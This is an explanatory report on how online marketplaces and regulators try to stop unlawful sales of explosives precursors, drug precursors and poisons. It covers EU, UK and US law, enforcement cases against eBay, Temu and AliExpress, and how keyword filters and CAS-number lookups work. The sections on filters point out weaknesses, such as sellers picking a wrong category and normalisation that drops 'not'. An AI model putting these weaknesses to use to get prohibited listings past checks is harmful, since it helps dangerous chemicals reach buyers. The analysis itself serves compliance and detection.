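# AI Assistance and the Evasion of Online Marketplace Controls on Restricted Materials

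## Restricted materials, online marketplaces and the points where a sale can be stopped

Restricted materials are goods that can cause serious harm and whose sale the law therefore bans, licenses or limits to certain buyers. They include explosives precursors, drug precursors and poisons. Online marketplaces, where independent sellers offer goods to buyers, try to prevent unlawful sales by screening listings, checking who sellers and buyers are, and reporting suspicious orders. An AI model that has learned the vocabulary and habits of the chemical trade can help a platform spot a forbidden offer or help someone hide one.

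Sales of restricted materials are hard to control mainly because most of these materials have lawful buyers. A precursor is a chemical with lawful uses that can also be turned into an explosive, a drug or a weapon. Businesses trade the vast majority of such chemicals for legitimate purposes, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2020), and private people may also have good reasons to want them, such as a hobby. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2025) puts lawful use of drug precursors in the EU at 10.6 million tonnes a year. In 2023 member states reported 2,100 incidents (seizures, thefts and stopped shipments) involving about 541 tonnes, roughly one part in 20,000 by weight. The comparison is crude because authorities can count only what they find, and much of the lawful tonnage is presumably sold under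 industrial contracts rather than through marketplaces. Even if the true figure for diversion were many times higher, nearly every purchase would still be legitimate.

The few harmful purchases do not always involve a criminal. Beijing News' *危化品随便卖，平台审核不能漏风* (2026), an editorial on lax platform checks, describes an 11-year-old boy in Hunan who was burned when a chemistry experiment exploded at home, and a 15-year-old in Guangzhou who had a similar accident a year earlier. Both had got their chemicals online. The newspaper's reporters then found they could buy such chemicals without showing any qualification or explaining the purpose. Yet the editorial accepts that farming, medicine and household disinfection depend on these substances, and that the law cannot and should not stop all trade in them.

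"Designer" precursors are an important exception. Criminals have commissioned these chemicals, which have no known legitimate use outside research, to get around existing controls. The European Commission reports that they made up about 90% of the 142.5 tonnes of key drug precursors (those that supply the core of the drug molecule) that EU authorities seized in 2023. Once somebody has identified such a substance, a marketplace can remove every offer of it without asking who the buyer is. The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), which monitors the United Nations drug treaties, has compiled a list of opioids with no known legitimate use. INCB (2021) credits the sharing of the list's fentanyl entries with the removal of almost 800 listings from one Latin American marketplace. The name on a listing is much less conclusive for a chemical with a large lawful trade.

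Lawmakers therefore control some materials more strictly than others. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) sets controls on each explosives precursor according to the threat it poses, the volume of trade in it, and whether a weaker version would still serve lawful users. It bars the general public from obtaining "restricted" precursors, the most tightly controlled class, unless a member state has set up a licensing scheme, and it requires suspicious orders for a wider class of "regulated" precursors to be reported. The Home Office's *Supplying explosives precursors and poisons* explains that Britain also has separate rules for regulated chemicals and for those that are only reportable.

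A listing is a seller's offer on a marketplace, with a title, description, images, category and price. A chokepoint is a step that someone seeking a restricted material must pass, where someone else can stop or notice the attempt. The number of chokepoints in a sale, and who can act at each, depends a good deal on the kind of marketplace.

### Kinds of marketplace

On a consumer marketplace, shops and small traders sell to the public through a single site, which usually takes the payment and often handles delivery. *Online marketplaces*, a guide from the British consumer group Which?, describes high-street chains that have opened their websites to outside sellers, which widens their range at little cost and earns them a cut of every sale. One supermarket offers over 200,000 products this way. By the end of 2025, more than 1,200 marketplaces had registered with the EU's product-safety portal,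 according to The Brussels Times' *Dangerous product alerts rise 13% as EU strengthens safety rules* (2026). Most of what the public knows about marketplace controls comes from a handful of very large companies, and the other sites may not have comparable controls.

Private individuals use person-to-person classifieds to sell items, often just one. The site may do little more than display the advertisement and pass on messages, while the buyer and seller arrange payment and handover themselves. Checks that rely on company documents cannot screen these sellers because they have none. Beijing News identifies private sellers with no business registration as a possible blind spot for regulators.

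Businesses use wholesale marketplaces to trade in bulk, including in raw chemicals, and buyers commonly pay by invoice or on credit. Latham (2026), in *The Storefront Loophole*, a study for the research group C4ADS, notes that sellers on these sites can publish their own email addresses, telephone numbers and websites, so a listing can serve as a company's home page. A buyer who finds a seller there can finish the deal elsewhere, which leaves the marketplace with a record of the introduction but not the sale. Latham found nine companies still advertising on three US-registered wholesale sites after American authorities had sanctioned or indicted the companies or seized their web domains. Latham says lawful and unlawful business on such sites is hard to tell apart.

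### One listing from sign-up to delivery

Suppose a small supplier wants to sell a regulated chemical on a consumer marketplace. The chemical has everyday trade uses, and the law allows professionals, but not the general public, to buy it.

The supplier first has to open a seller account, and the marketplace can turn the applicant away based on paperwork about a person and a firm. Amazon asks for government-issued identification, business credentials, bank statements and proof of address, and compares them with other databases where it can, according to its *Trustworthy Shopping Experience Report* (2026). In PYMNTS's *Amazon Recasts Marketplace Fraud as a Broader Trust Problem*, an Amazon executive said the aim is to establish whether the applicant is a real person, whether that person has a connection to a real business, and whether the money flows to that business. None of these questions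 concerns chemicals, and a seller may pass honestly and post something unlawful a year later, which is one reason Amazon keeps monitoring accounts after they open and sometimes verifies them again.

Next the supplier uploads the listing, and the marketplace learns what the supplier says it is selling. The marketplace can refuse the whole category, or hold the listing until the supplier produces more documents. For safety-sensitive products, Amazon may ask for supply chain records and evidence of proper storage and handling before an offer can appear.

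Software then examines the listing. The simplest kind is a keyword filter, which blocks or flags text that matches an entry on a list. Newer systems also check images, prices and the seller's past behaviour. Amazon reported billions of attempted changes to its product pages per day in 2024, too many for any human workforce to check. The software can block the listing, let it through or pass it to a person, but it has no information about the buyer because there isn't one yet.

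If the software flags the listing, a member of the safety or compliance staff may review it. The reviewer can weigh context that a filter lacks and ask the supplier for an explanation. The European Commission recommends review by trained people as a safeguard against errors by automated systems. But reviewers are scarce. In 2023 Amazon checked an average of 46,000 listing changes a day by hand under its policies on offensive and controversial products. That is fewer than one in 20,000 of the billions of daily changes, though it covers only one of many policy areas and the two figures come from different years.

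Our supplier's listing passes and goes live, and shoppers can find it by searching. The marketplace can still hide or remove it, and customers, rival sellers, journalists and officials can now see the page and complain about it. They can judge it from the same words and pictures the software checked, plus any knowledge they have of the trade. Amazon has also begun using AI agents to search continuously for products that got past its earlier controls.

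Once an order is placed, the buyer can be checked, and information about the buyer matters most for a chemical with lawful uses. European Union law puts the main duty on the seller. The EU regards marketplaces as intermediaries, which must help their sellers verify a customer's identity or licence but need not do so themselves. The supplier in this example therefore asks who the buyer is, what trade the buyer follows and what the chemical is for, and judges whether the answers are consistent. Either the supplier or the marketplace may refuse the order. The marketplace has less paperwork about this purchase but holds the account's history, including dealings with other sellers. Both must report a suspicious transaction, meaning an order or attempted order that gives reasonable grounds to suspect unlawful use.

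A bank, card company or online payment service handles the payment and can decline the transaction or close an account. It holds the names of payer and payee, the amount and perhaps a pattern of earlier transfers, but its records rarely describe the goods in a way a chemist would find useful. The INCB covers payment under "monetization", one of its "4Ms" of trafficking, alongside manufacture, marketing and movement. Each of the four involves legitimate companies that could notice something, and the INCB seeks their voluntary cooperation. Latham likewise urges payment, hosting and shipping firms to screen their customers against sanctions lists and indictment records.

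The last chance to stop a sale is to check the parcel or the person receiving it. A marketplace that stores goods in its own warehouse can inspect them. Amazon, for example, photographs products in its warehouses to look for damage, expired dates and missing safety information. A camera can check a package against its catalogue entry, but it can't establish what is inside a sealed bottle. The courier may be the first person to meet the buyer. For a sale to a licensed member of the public, the European Commission advises the courier to compare the customer's face with the identity document, and the document with the licence, and never to leave the package with anyone else. The seller remains responsible for verification.

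A parcel that crosses a border also passes through customs, where officers can open or seize it. The World Customs Organization's *E-commerce becoming a primary conduit for global illicit trade* (2026) reports that e-commerce accounted for close to half of all cases in the organization's latest annual survey of illicit trade. The figure covers all contraband and counts cases that customs services reported, so it is a poor guide to how many restricted chemicals get through. The organization has worked with the INCB and the Universal Postal Union since 2018 on traffickers' use of postal and express services, according to its *Protecting Society*.

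No one along this route has all the information about a sale. The people and programs that check the listing have information about the seller and the goods, but there is no buyer yet to assess. The courier meets the buyer but may never have read the listing. This hardly matters for a substance with no lawful use, since the listing alone is enough reason to reject it. But the same listing for our supplier's chemical could lead to a proper sale or a dangerous one, and even a perfect listing filter could not distinguish between them.

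### Precision and recall

Recall and precision measure how well a detector works. Recall is the share of prohibited listings that the detector catches. Precision is the share of flagged listings that are prohibited.

A hypothetical marketplace has 10,000 chemical listings, 20 of them prohibited. A detector flags 50 listings, of which 16 are prohibited. Its recall is 16 ÷ 20, or 80%, and its precision is 16 ÷ 50, or 32%. Four prohibited listings stay up, and 34 legitimate ones wait while somebody checks them. A more sensitive detector would probably catch some of the missing four but raise more false alarms. Overall accuracy isn't a useful measure here, because a detector that never flagged anything would classify 99.8% of the listings correctly.

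Precision also falls when prohibited listings are rarer. If the same 20 prohibited listings were among 100,000 instead, a detector with the same error rates would still catch 16, but it would also flag about 340 lawful listings, and its precision would drop below 5%. Reviewers would have to check about 21 lawful listings for each prohibited one, which is why a platform with few reviewers may settle for lower recall.

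Recall is also much harder to measure, because it requires an estimate of what the detector missed, which company statistics often omit. For example, Amazon states that its controls blocked more than 99.9% of suspected infringing listings before a brand owner had to find and report them. That figure, which concerns trademarks and copyright, is easy to misread as recall, but it excludes infringing listings that nobody suspected.

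### Adviser, agent and detector

An AI system can play three roles in a marketplace sale. One is as an adviser, answering questions from a buyer or seller who then acts alone. A small firm might ask a chatbot which category its product belongs in or what documents a supplier will want to see. Someone with worse intentions might ask similar-sounding questions. The marketplace normally has no record of the conversation, so any protection at that stage has to come from the AI developer or from the person not knowing what to ask.

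An AI system acting as an agent searches, posts listings or places orders on a user's behalf. These agents leave traces on the marketplace, but the marketplace may have more trouble telling whose intentions are behind an order, which is a problem for any check that depends on questioning the customer.

A platform may use AI as a detector to examine a seller's identity papers, the text and pictures of a listing, or the links between accounts that appear unrelated. Amazon's continuous audits count as detection, even though the company's description uses the word "agentic", because the software acts for the marketplace and not for a customer. AI already has its most routine influence over sales through detection, because on a site with billions of changes a day it largely determines which listings human reviewers read.

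## What the law requires of marketplaces and sellers

Under the EU's Regulation 2019/1148, which has applied since February 2021, the small supplier in our example is responsible for verification and shares responsibility for reporting with the marketplace. The law it replaced had worked poorly. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2018)209* (2018) reports that some sellers did not know their obligations, some carried out no checks, and some member states did not inspect systematically.

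### Regulation 2019/1148, duty by duty

The general public may not buy, import, possess or use restricted precursors. The European Union defines the general public as any person or company acting for purposes outside their own trade, business or profession. A registered company that wants a chemical unrelated to its work therefore counts as the general public, while a part-time farmer with a small plot can qualify as a professional user.

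If a member state licenses private individuals, the authority must first consider whether the applicant needs the substance, whether a weaker product would do, how the applicant will store it, and whether the applicant has a criminal record anywhere in the Union. It must refuse the licence if it has reasonable grounds to doubt the purpose. A licence lasts three years at most, and other member states may recognise it but don't have to, so a seller who ships abroad must know the rules at the destination. For some restricted precursors, no licence is possible.

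A seller that supplies another trader must also tell that trader about the restrictions and reporting rules. A seller that supplies end users must be able to show inspectors that its sales staff know which products contain regulated precursors. In the Regulation's preamble, the European Union suggests putting this information in the product's barcode. A marketplace must make sure its sellers are informed of their obligations, but need not train its own staff in them.

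The seller must also verify buyers at the point of sale. When the buyer is a licensed member of the public, the seller checks their identity and licence at every transaction and writes the amount sold on the licence. A business buyer must provide proof of its representative's identity, the company's details and the intended use, and the seller judges whether that use fits the buyer's trade. The seller keeps these records for 18 months. A marketplace only has to "take measures to help ensure" that its sellers do all this, for instance by offering a tool for checking licences. This wording is so loose that two marketplaces could do very different amounts of work and both claim to comply.

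Sellers and marketplaces have the same duties on suspicious transactions. Both must have "appropriate, reasonable and proportionate" procedures to detect them, and both must report them to a national contact point that operates around the clock. They may refuse a suspicious order, but they must report it within 24 hours of considering it suspicious, even if the sale never goes through. Without the duty to have detection procedures, a company could avoid reporting by never checking for suspicious transactions.

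The Regulation lists five signs of a suspicious customer. Three of them (vagueness about the purpose, an implausible explanation, and unwillingness to prove identity) normally come to light only when somebody questions the buyer, which a marketplace is not required to do. The other two concern what the customer orders and how the customer wants to pay, which a marketplace may be able to see in its own records. The Regulation leaves the definition of an adequate procedure fairly open. The European Commission has published guidelines, but they carry a disclaimer that only the Court of Justice can interpret EU law authoritatively.

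The Regulation does not exempt small marketplaces or private sellers. A seller is anyone who makes a regulated precursor available on the market, whether for payment or free, which seems broad enough to include a person disposing of a leftover container through a classified advertisement. The definition of a marketplace is narrower, covering services that let the two sides "conclude transactions". It does not clearly include the wholesale sites Latham studied when they only introduce a buyer to a seller who completes the sale by email. Member states set the penalties for ignoring these duties, so they vary across the Union.

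### The argument over intermediaries

The Commission's original proposal would have exempted most marketplaces from the detection duty by excluding "online marketplaces that act as an intermediary." The Commission included this exemption because of the e-Commerce Directive of 2000, which protected companies that host other people's content from liability for material they did not know about and barred governments from requiring them to monitor everything they host.

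In their *EE, LT, LU, SK proposal on Article 9* (2018), Estonia, Lithuania, Luxembourg and Slovakia sought to limit what marketplaces would have to monitor and to spare them liability for transactions they missed despite due diligence. They argued that to find suspicious orders, a marketplace would first have to learn the chemical composition of a great variety of products and work out which might contain a regulated precursor. It would then have to build a way for sellers to declare the contents and write rules for judging the transactions. The marketplace might still overlook a type of product, sellers might declare nothing or declare it inaccurately, and the rules might miss relevant orders. Many smaller marketplaces would also lack the resources for these controls, which is apparently what the paper means in a sentence that seems to be missing a "not".

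The Council and the Parliament both wanted to delete the exemption. The Parliament proposed only the deletion, while the Council also added the words "appropriate, reasonable and proportionate" and tied the procedures to the particular environment in which the goods are sold. Commission officials accepted in a January 2019 discussion paper that the Council's wording was narrow enough to avoid a general monitoring duty. They objected to a line directing national authorities to balance public security against fundamental rights, because it implied that those authorities could define further obligations for marketplaces. The line does not appear in the final text.

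The preamble states that marketplaces should not be liable under the Regulation for transactions they failed to detect despite having reasonable procedures. In January 2019 the Commission described this protection as part of the operative text, but the adopted articles do not include it. A preamble guides courts in interpreting a law but does not normally create rights by itself, so the protection is probably weaker than the one the negotiators had discussed.

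The four governments were right that detection would be incomplete. That is a reason to excuse marketplaces for honest failures to detect, as the governments proposed and the preamble does, but a much weaker reason to exempt intermediaries altogether, as the Commission first wanted. The governments' point about small marketplaces is harder to answer, because "proportionate" is the only word in the Regulation that eases the burden on those businesses.

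### Revision, and a different approach for drug precursors

The European Commission has started to revise Regulation 2019/1148 but had not proposed a new text by February 2026, when it wrote in its counter-terrorism agenda that it was still "reviewing" the rules. Europalov's *Regelverk mot hjemmelaget sprengstoff (revisjonsforslag 2024)*, a page on a Norwegian site that tracks EU legislation, lists the revision as in preparation. The Commission asked for evidence in the summer of 2024 and held a consultation from March to June 2025. The consultation, described in the Commission's *Marketing and use of explosives precursors*, covered the threat from alternative precursors and ways of controlling them. The Union's internal security strategy, in the Commission's *Annexes to COM(2025)148* (2025), promises to extend the rules to other "high-risk chemicals". A longer list would help authorities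 respond to changes in what criminals use, but it would also give marketplaces more products to identify.

Drug precursors come under separate rules, and traders' duties currently depend on the category of chemical. Traders may have to hold a licence or registration, secure their premises, name a responsible officer, keep records for three years, report suspicious transactions, and sell only to licensed or registered customers. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation on monitoring and controlling drug precursors* (2025) would merge the two existing regulations, one for trade inside the EU and one for trade across its borders, and add a category for designer precursors. The European Parliament's *Monitoring and controlling drug precursors* (2025) puts the expected saving in paperwork at €25.27 million a year. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes the proposal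 as an attempt to cut administrative work and make the rules easier to adapt to changes in the drug market.

The text that two parliamentary committees approved in November 2026 would give marketplaces a much more active role than the explosives rules do. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade* (2026) reports that a marketplace would have to verify a seller's authorisation before a listing goes live. It would also have to require corrections, suspend sellers or remove listings that broke the rules, and report unauthorised sellers, or face penalties. The vote was 85 to four, with six abstentions. If Parliament's plenary session of 11–12 November raised no objection, negotiations with governments could begin once the Council had its own position.

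Checking a seller's authorisation is easier than judging whether an order is suspicious, because the seller is either on an official register or not, but an authorised seller can still sell to the wrong person. The Commission counted about 4,000 active licences and registrations in 2023. Companies that trade only bulk chemicals within the EU currently need neither, so today's registers leave out many lawful sellers, although the new rules would require more suppliers to register.

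### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied to online platforms generally since February 2024, covers every kind of product. A marketplace where consumers buy from traders must obtain each trader's name and contact details, a copy of an identity document, payment account details and any company registration number. The trader must also promise in writing to offer only lawful products. Before letting the trader sell, the marketplace must make its best efforts to assess whether this information is reliable and complete, and it must suspend traders who do not correct false or missing details. Once products are on sale, it must make reasonable efforts to check at random whether official databases list any of them as illegal. If it learns that a trader has sold something illegal, it must warn recent buyers.

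These rules establish who the seller is but provide little information about a chemical or its buyer. They also do not cover purely business-to-business marketplaces or private individuals selling their own goods, and they exempt most small companies that run marketplaces.

Another provision applies to all hosting services, including marketplaces. According to the European Commission's summary, a provider must promptly alert the authorities when it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Such information could include an attempt to buy a poison. The provision does not require companies to search for it, and the Act keeps the old ban on general monitoring duties.

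Marketplaces seem to comply more readily with duties about themselves than with duties about individual listings. In 2026, authorities checked nearly 1,700 listings for childcare and gym products on 35 marketplaces under the EU's separate product-safety rules. The Brussels Times' *EU spotlights progress in product safety rules, but 42% listings fall short* (2026) reports that 91% of the marketplaces had registered with the EU's safety portal and named a contact for authorities, up from 53% a year earlier. Yet 42% of the listings lacked required details. These products are unlike chemicals, but the same difficulty applies, because a marketplace can name a contact quickly but relies on sellers to fill in the details of millions of listings.

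The largest platforms must also assess and reduce the risk that their services spread illegal goods, and the Commission's cases against AliExpress and Temu concern this duty more than trader identity. The Commission opened proceedings against AliExpress in March 2024. In June 2025 it accepted binding commitments from the company on matters including trader traceability and the detection of illegal products such as medicines. It also preliminarily found that AliExpress had underestimated the risk from illegal products, had not properly applied its penalties to repeat offenders, and had moderation systems that dishonest traders could manipulate.

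The Temu case began in October 2024. In July 2025 the Commission made a preliminary finding that Temu had not properly assessed the risk of illegal products on its site. After carrying out a test-shopping exercise, officials concluded that consumers were very likely to come across non-compliant goods, such as baby toys and small electronics. They criticised Temu for basing its risk assessment on general industry information instead of details of its own marketplace. A preliminary finding is an accusation the company can answer, and neither case had led to a fine by the end of July 2025. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover, which would be far more than most penalties for breaking chemical-sales rules.

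The Brussels Times' *EU pushes tougher customs rules for online platforms* describes an agreed EU customs reform that would make platforms more responsible for parcels sent straight to customers from outside the EU. This could matter for restricted materials because national inspectors, who can visit local suppliers, have little power over those on other continents.

### Poisons and explosives precursors in Britain

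Britain controls both poisons and explosives precursors under the Poisons Act 1972, as amended. A member of the public needs a Home Office licence to import, acquire, possess or use a "regulated" substance, roughly equivalent to "restricted" in EU law. The seller must check the licence and matching photo identification. Buyers need no licence for a further class of "reportable" substances, but sellers must watch for suspicious transactions.

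Amendments that took effect in October 2023 brought the British system closer to the EU's. Sellers must collect information about business customers and how they intend to use the substance, and both sellers and online marketplaces must report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. Supplying a regulated substance to an unlicensed member of the public, or possessing one without a licence, can lead to two years in prison.

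British marketplaces can use the same procedure to report suspected poisoning plots and suspected explosives manufacture. EU Regulation 2019/1148 defines a suspicious transaction as one that may lead to the illicit manufacture of explosives, so a marketplace under that regulation that suspects a customer of planning a poisoning would have to look to other EU or national rules.

### The United States

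The United States has no general federal counterpart to Regulation 2019/1148 and relies heavily on voluntary cooperation from retailers to control explosives precursors. It regulates drug precursors more closely. Under the Controlled Substances Act, companies that handle certain listed chemicals must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), identify their customers and keep records. They must also report orders of extraordinary size, unusual methods of payment or delivery, and other circumstances suggesting that the chemical will be used illegally. They must make these reports orally as soon as practicable and then in writing. Companies that handle tablet presses or capsule-filling machines have similar duties.

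The INFORM Consumers Act, in force since June 2023, concerns sellers of ordinary consumer products. Marketplaces must collect and verify the bank details, tax number and contact information of third-party sellers above a certain size, and suspend those who do not comply. They must also let shoppers see who the largest of these sellers are and report suspicious activity. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general enforce the Act, and each violation can cost more than $50,000. In September 2025 Temu agreed to pay $2 million over allegations that it had not given shoppers some of the required seller details and reporting tools. Congress was mainly concerned with stolen and counterfeit goods, and the Act does not require a marketplace to find out whether a seller may lawfully handle a chemical.

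Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 makes it difficult to hold a marketplace responsible for what its sellers offer. It bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information someone else supplied. Courts have applied this to sellers' listings as well as comments and posts. The immunity does not extend to federal criminal law, but government agencies bring many of their cases as civil claims.

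In January 2024 eBay agreed to pay $59 million to settle the Justice Department's allegations about thousands of pill presses and capsule-filling machines sold through its site. According to the department, eBay had not met the Controlled Substances Act's requirements to identify buyers, keep records and report sales. Hundreds of people who bought pill presses had also bought moulds or stamps for imitating the products of legitimate drug companies. eBay admitted no liability and agreed to strengthen its compliance programme. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether Section 230 would have protected the company.

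In the second case, the Justice Department sued eBay in September 2023 on behalf of the Environmental Protection Agency. It alleged that the site had enabled the sale of more than 343,000 devices for defeating vehicle emission controls, at least 23,000 unregistered, misbranded or restricted pesticide products, and more than 5,600 paint-stripping products containing a regulated chemical. The maximum penalty for the vehicle devices alone was about $1.9 billion. The government argued that it was targeting eBay's part in the sales, not its publication of listings. A federal judge in Brooklyn dismissed the suit in September 2024, holding that Section 230 protected eBay and that the administrative and technical support it gave sellers did not materially contribute to what made the products unlawful.

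Under the judge's reasoning, a US marketplace could host the listing for a banned chemical, show it in search results and process the payment without civil liability under these environmental laws. This was only one trial court's decision, and other courts may draw the line between selling and publishing differently. The $59 million settlement set no precedent, so it is weaker evidence that marketplaces are liable than its size might suggest.

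| Rules | Goods covered | Who must check | What must be reported | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2019/1148 | Explosives precursors | Seller checks the buyer; seller and marketplace look for suspicious orders | Suspicious transactions, within 24 hours; sellers also report significant losses and thefts | Set by each member state |
| EU drug-precursor rules (current) | Listed drug precursors | Licensed or registered traders | Suspicious transactions | Set by each member state |
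| EU Digital Services Act | All products | Marketplace checks the trader | Suspected crimes threatening life or safety | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
| UK Poisons Act | Poisons and explosives precursors | Seller checks the buyer | Suspicious transactions, within 24 hours, by sellers and marketplaces | Up to two years in prison for unlicensed supply or possession |
| US INFORM Consumers Act | New or unused consumer products | Marketplace checks larger sellers | No routine reports to government; shoppers can report suspicious activity to the marketplace | Over $50,000 per violation |
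| US Controlled Substances Act | Listed drug precursors; pill-making machines | Companies that handle the goods | Suspicious orders, unusual losses and machine sales, to the DEA | Civil fines; prison for some offences |

### Is monitoring disproportionate?

Opponents of general monitoring object to its cost and its effect on privacy. Reporting a suspicious transaction means giving the authorities a customer's personal details, and the European Union acknowledges in the Regulation's preamble that this interferes with the right to private life. Because harmful buyers are so rare, many reports will concern innocent people. A mistaken report can put a gardener or a small manufacturer in a police file, which is more serious than the delay a seller faces when a listing is held by mistake. The Court of Justice similarly held in *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), a trademark case, that courts could not order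 a marketplace to monitor all the data of each of its customers to prevent future infringements.

A seller knows only about its own orders, while the marketplace holds the account's history across all its sellers, and sometimes only that history is suspicious. The pill-press case is the clearest example. A person who sells a press to a hobbyist making vitamin tablets may have no reason for concern, and may never learn that the same customer bought a counterfeit mould from another shop. eBay had both purchases in its records. Payment companies also see some of this pattern, however, and no single marketplace sees what a customer buys on other sites.

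The disagreement is largely about whether a marketplace can monitor some transactions without monitoring everything. Regulation 2019/1148 limits the duty to regulated precursors, on the assumption that it can. But a marketplace must first find those products, and if sellers do not declare what their goods contain, it has to scan many unrelated listings. The four governments identified this problem in 2018. It is now much smaller for the biggest companies, since Amazon and others already scan their whole catalogues for their own reasons, and the extra step is to look more closely at orders for a limited set of products. For a small classifieds site, the scanning itself could be the main expense.

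Scanning listings is also much less intrusive than scanning customers. A marketplace can examine every chemical listing without learning who buys, then review purchase histories only for the products it flags. A duty limited in this way seems justified for large marketplaces, and the pill-press allegations suggest that leaving detection to individual sellers would miss cases that are obvious from the combined records. The case for imposing it on small sites is weaker. Member states must send the Commission yearly counts of suspicious-transaction reports, separated into online and offline activity. If the counts also recorded who made each report, the Commission could see whether marketplaces find orders that sellers miss.

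## Keyword filters and product identifiers

Marketplaces that scan listings for restricted materials usually check the text first. According to its *EU Store Transparency Report* (2024), Amazon runs "thousands of keyword-based algorithms" alongside machine-learning models over its whole European catalogue, with adjustments for each country's language and rules. It also applies keyword lists to shoppers' searches, so a search for "guns", for example, brings up no advertisements. At Mercari, a Japanese app where individuals sell second-hand goods, customer-support staff write detection rules by hand, according to the company's *Auto Content Moderation for Trust & Safety*.

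### From text to decision

After the small supplier from the earlier example enters a title, description, category and price for its chemical, the filter first normalises the text, converting different ways of writing the same thing to one form. It might put everything in lower case, split the text into words and drop very common words. Tran, Nguyen and Wilson (2026) used these steps to prepare text for simple classifiers in *Detection of Illicit Content on Online Marketplaces using Large Language Models*. The filter may also have to reconcile different scripts. Ueta, Nagarajan and Sango (2020), in *Auto Content Moderation in C2C e-Commerce*, give the example of a sportswear brand whose name Mercari's sellers write in capitals, lower case and two Japanese scripts.

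Normalisation that strips the numbers, hyphens and brackets from systematic chemical names may merge the names of different compounds, because those characters show how the atoms are arranged. The lists of common words that filters remove often include "not", and a filter that removes it cannot distinguish "does not contain" from "does contain".

The filter then compares the normalised text with its list, and one entry matches the supplier's title. A very basic filter would stop there, but most marketplaces weigh the match against the rest of the listing, because a chemical's name under "laboratory supplies" probably refers to a bottle of it, while the same name under "books" probably refers to a textbook. An unusual price can also suggest that a listing isn't for the product its title names. But *Image Matters* (Gandhi, Kokkula et al., 2019), a study of product images at Walmart, points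 out that a harmless product can have a forbidden picture, which a detector that checks only titles would miss.

Finally, the marketplace blocks the listing, queues it for review or lets it through. eBay (2022) describes algorithms that flag an item for an investigator or, in some cases, block it and send the seller a message about the policy. Slides by sugan (2021), a technical lead at Mercari, show rules that warn or stop a seller before the listing goes up, and a further check afterwards that can lead to automatic deletion or a review by customer support. Amazon's tools act automatically only when they identify prohibited content with high confidence. Our supplier's chemical has lawful buyers, so a review or a request for documents makes more sense than an outright block.

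### Exact, approximate and context matching

Exact matching flags a listing only if it contains an entry from the list, letter for letter. Staff can add an entry quickly and tell a seller which word caused the block. Mercari kept its keyword rules partly because staff could revise them quickly, even after it had built machine-learning models to monitor messages between users. *Textual Content Moderation in C2C Marketplace* (Shido, Liu and Umezawa, 2022) explains that the models are hard to update in time when the rules change suddenly, as when a local government banned the resale of medical masks during the COVID-19 pandemic.

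Exact matching misses any name or spelling that isn't on the list. Even without coded terms meant to disguise it, one chemical may have a systematic name, an older common name, several trade names and equivalents in other languages.

Approximate matching also matches text that is close to an entry. A common method counts the letters you would have to add, remove or change to turn one word into the other. Allowing a difference of one letter catches many typing errors, but it works badly for chemical names because different substances can have names one letter apart, such as "sulfite" and "sulfate". Allowing more differences catches more misspellings but also flags more innocent products, especially when the name on the list is short and resembles many ordinary words.

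A context rule adds a condition to the match. It may flag a name only in certain categories, or ignore it after the words "free from". These rules can remove many false alarms when sellers describe their goods accurately. But sellers choose the category, so a rule that depends on it will miss a listing placed in the wrong one, whether by mistake or on purpose. Ueta and colleagues describe rule-based systems as easy to develop but hard to manage. A marketplace with separate rules for each product, language and country will probably lose track of some of them.

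### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a marketplace has 10 million listings, of which 1,000 are prohibited. Its filter catches 90% of the prohibited listings and wrongly flags only 0.5% of the rest. That sounds like a good filter. It catches 900 prohibited listings, but 0.5% of the 9,999,000 lawful ones is 49,995, so its precision is

900 ÷ (900 + 49,995) ≈ 1.8%.

Reviewers would have to look at about 56 lawful listings for every prohibited one. If each listing took two minutes, the queue would take almost 1,700 hours.

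Now suppose a second check on the flagged listings keeps 90% of the true flags and 2% of the false ones, leaving 810 prohibited listings and about 1,000 lawful ones. Precision rises to 810 ÷ 1,810, or about 45%, and reviewing the remaining listings takes about 60 hours. Recall falls from 90% to 81%, because the second check discards 90 prohibited listings that the filter had flagged. To reach the same precision in one step, a filter with 90% recall could wrongly flag only about one lawful listing in 9,000, instead of one in 200.

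This works only if the second check makes different mistakes from the filter. If it relies on the same title, it will probably make the same error about the same textbook, and far more than 2% of the false flags will survive. The second check needs information the filter didn't use, such as the picture or the seller's history. The marketplace can use a slow, expensive check because only about one listing in 200 reaches it.

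Walmart's engineers used a similar arrangement for images. Gandhi and colleagues report that people had to review thousands of images to find one that broke the rules. Running every detector on every image would have been too slow and expensive, so a fast classifier first sorted the images by product type and sent only certain types to slower detectors. Images of toys, for example, went to the weapons detector. Images of products with no known link to a violation skipped the slower detectors, which saved money but could let through violations on unexpected types of products.

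Mercari's moderators set a daily limit on alerts for each type of violation, based on how many listings staff can review, and its engineers compare models by their precision within that limit. In the company's separate system for users' messages, Shido and colleagues found that a learned model could identify as many violations as the keyword rules with 16% as many alerts. A limit keeps the queue manageable, but violations that rank below the cutoff go unreviewed, and precision within the limit does not measure how many there are.

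### Registry numbers and customs codes

Keyword filters make many mistakes because names are ambiguous. Chemists can identify substances more precisely by CAS number, a unique number that the Chemical Abstracts Service assigns to each substance in its registry. The number is the same in every language, and its last digit is calculated from the others, so software can detect most typing errors. Many official control lists include CAS numbers, which lets software check a substance with a simple lookup. Whenever a user asks how to make a substance, the AI chemistry agent in *ChemCrow* (2023) compares the substance's CAS number with lists of chemical weapons and their precursors, and stops if it finds a match.

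A CAS number can be too precise for a law that covers more than one form of a chemical. Salts and other variants have different numbers from the parent substance, according to the Stimson Center's project page *The Nonproliferation Cheminformatics Compliance Tool (NCCT) Proof-of-Concept* (2023). Mixtures may also have different numbers. A marketplace that copies only the number on the official list may miss products that the law covers.

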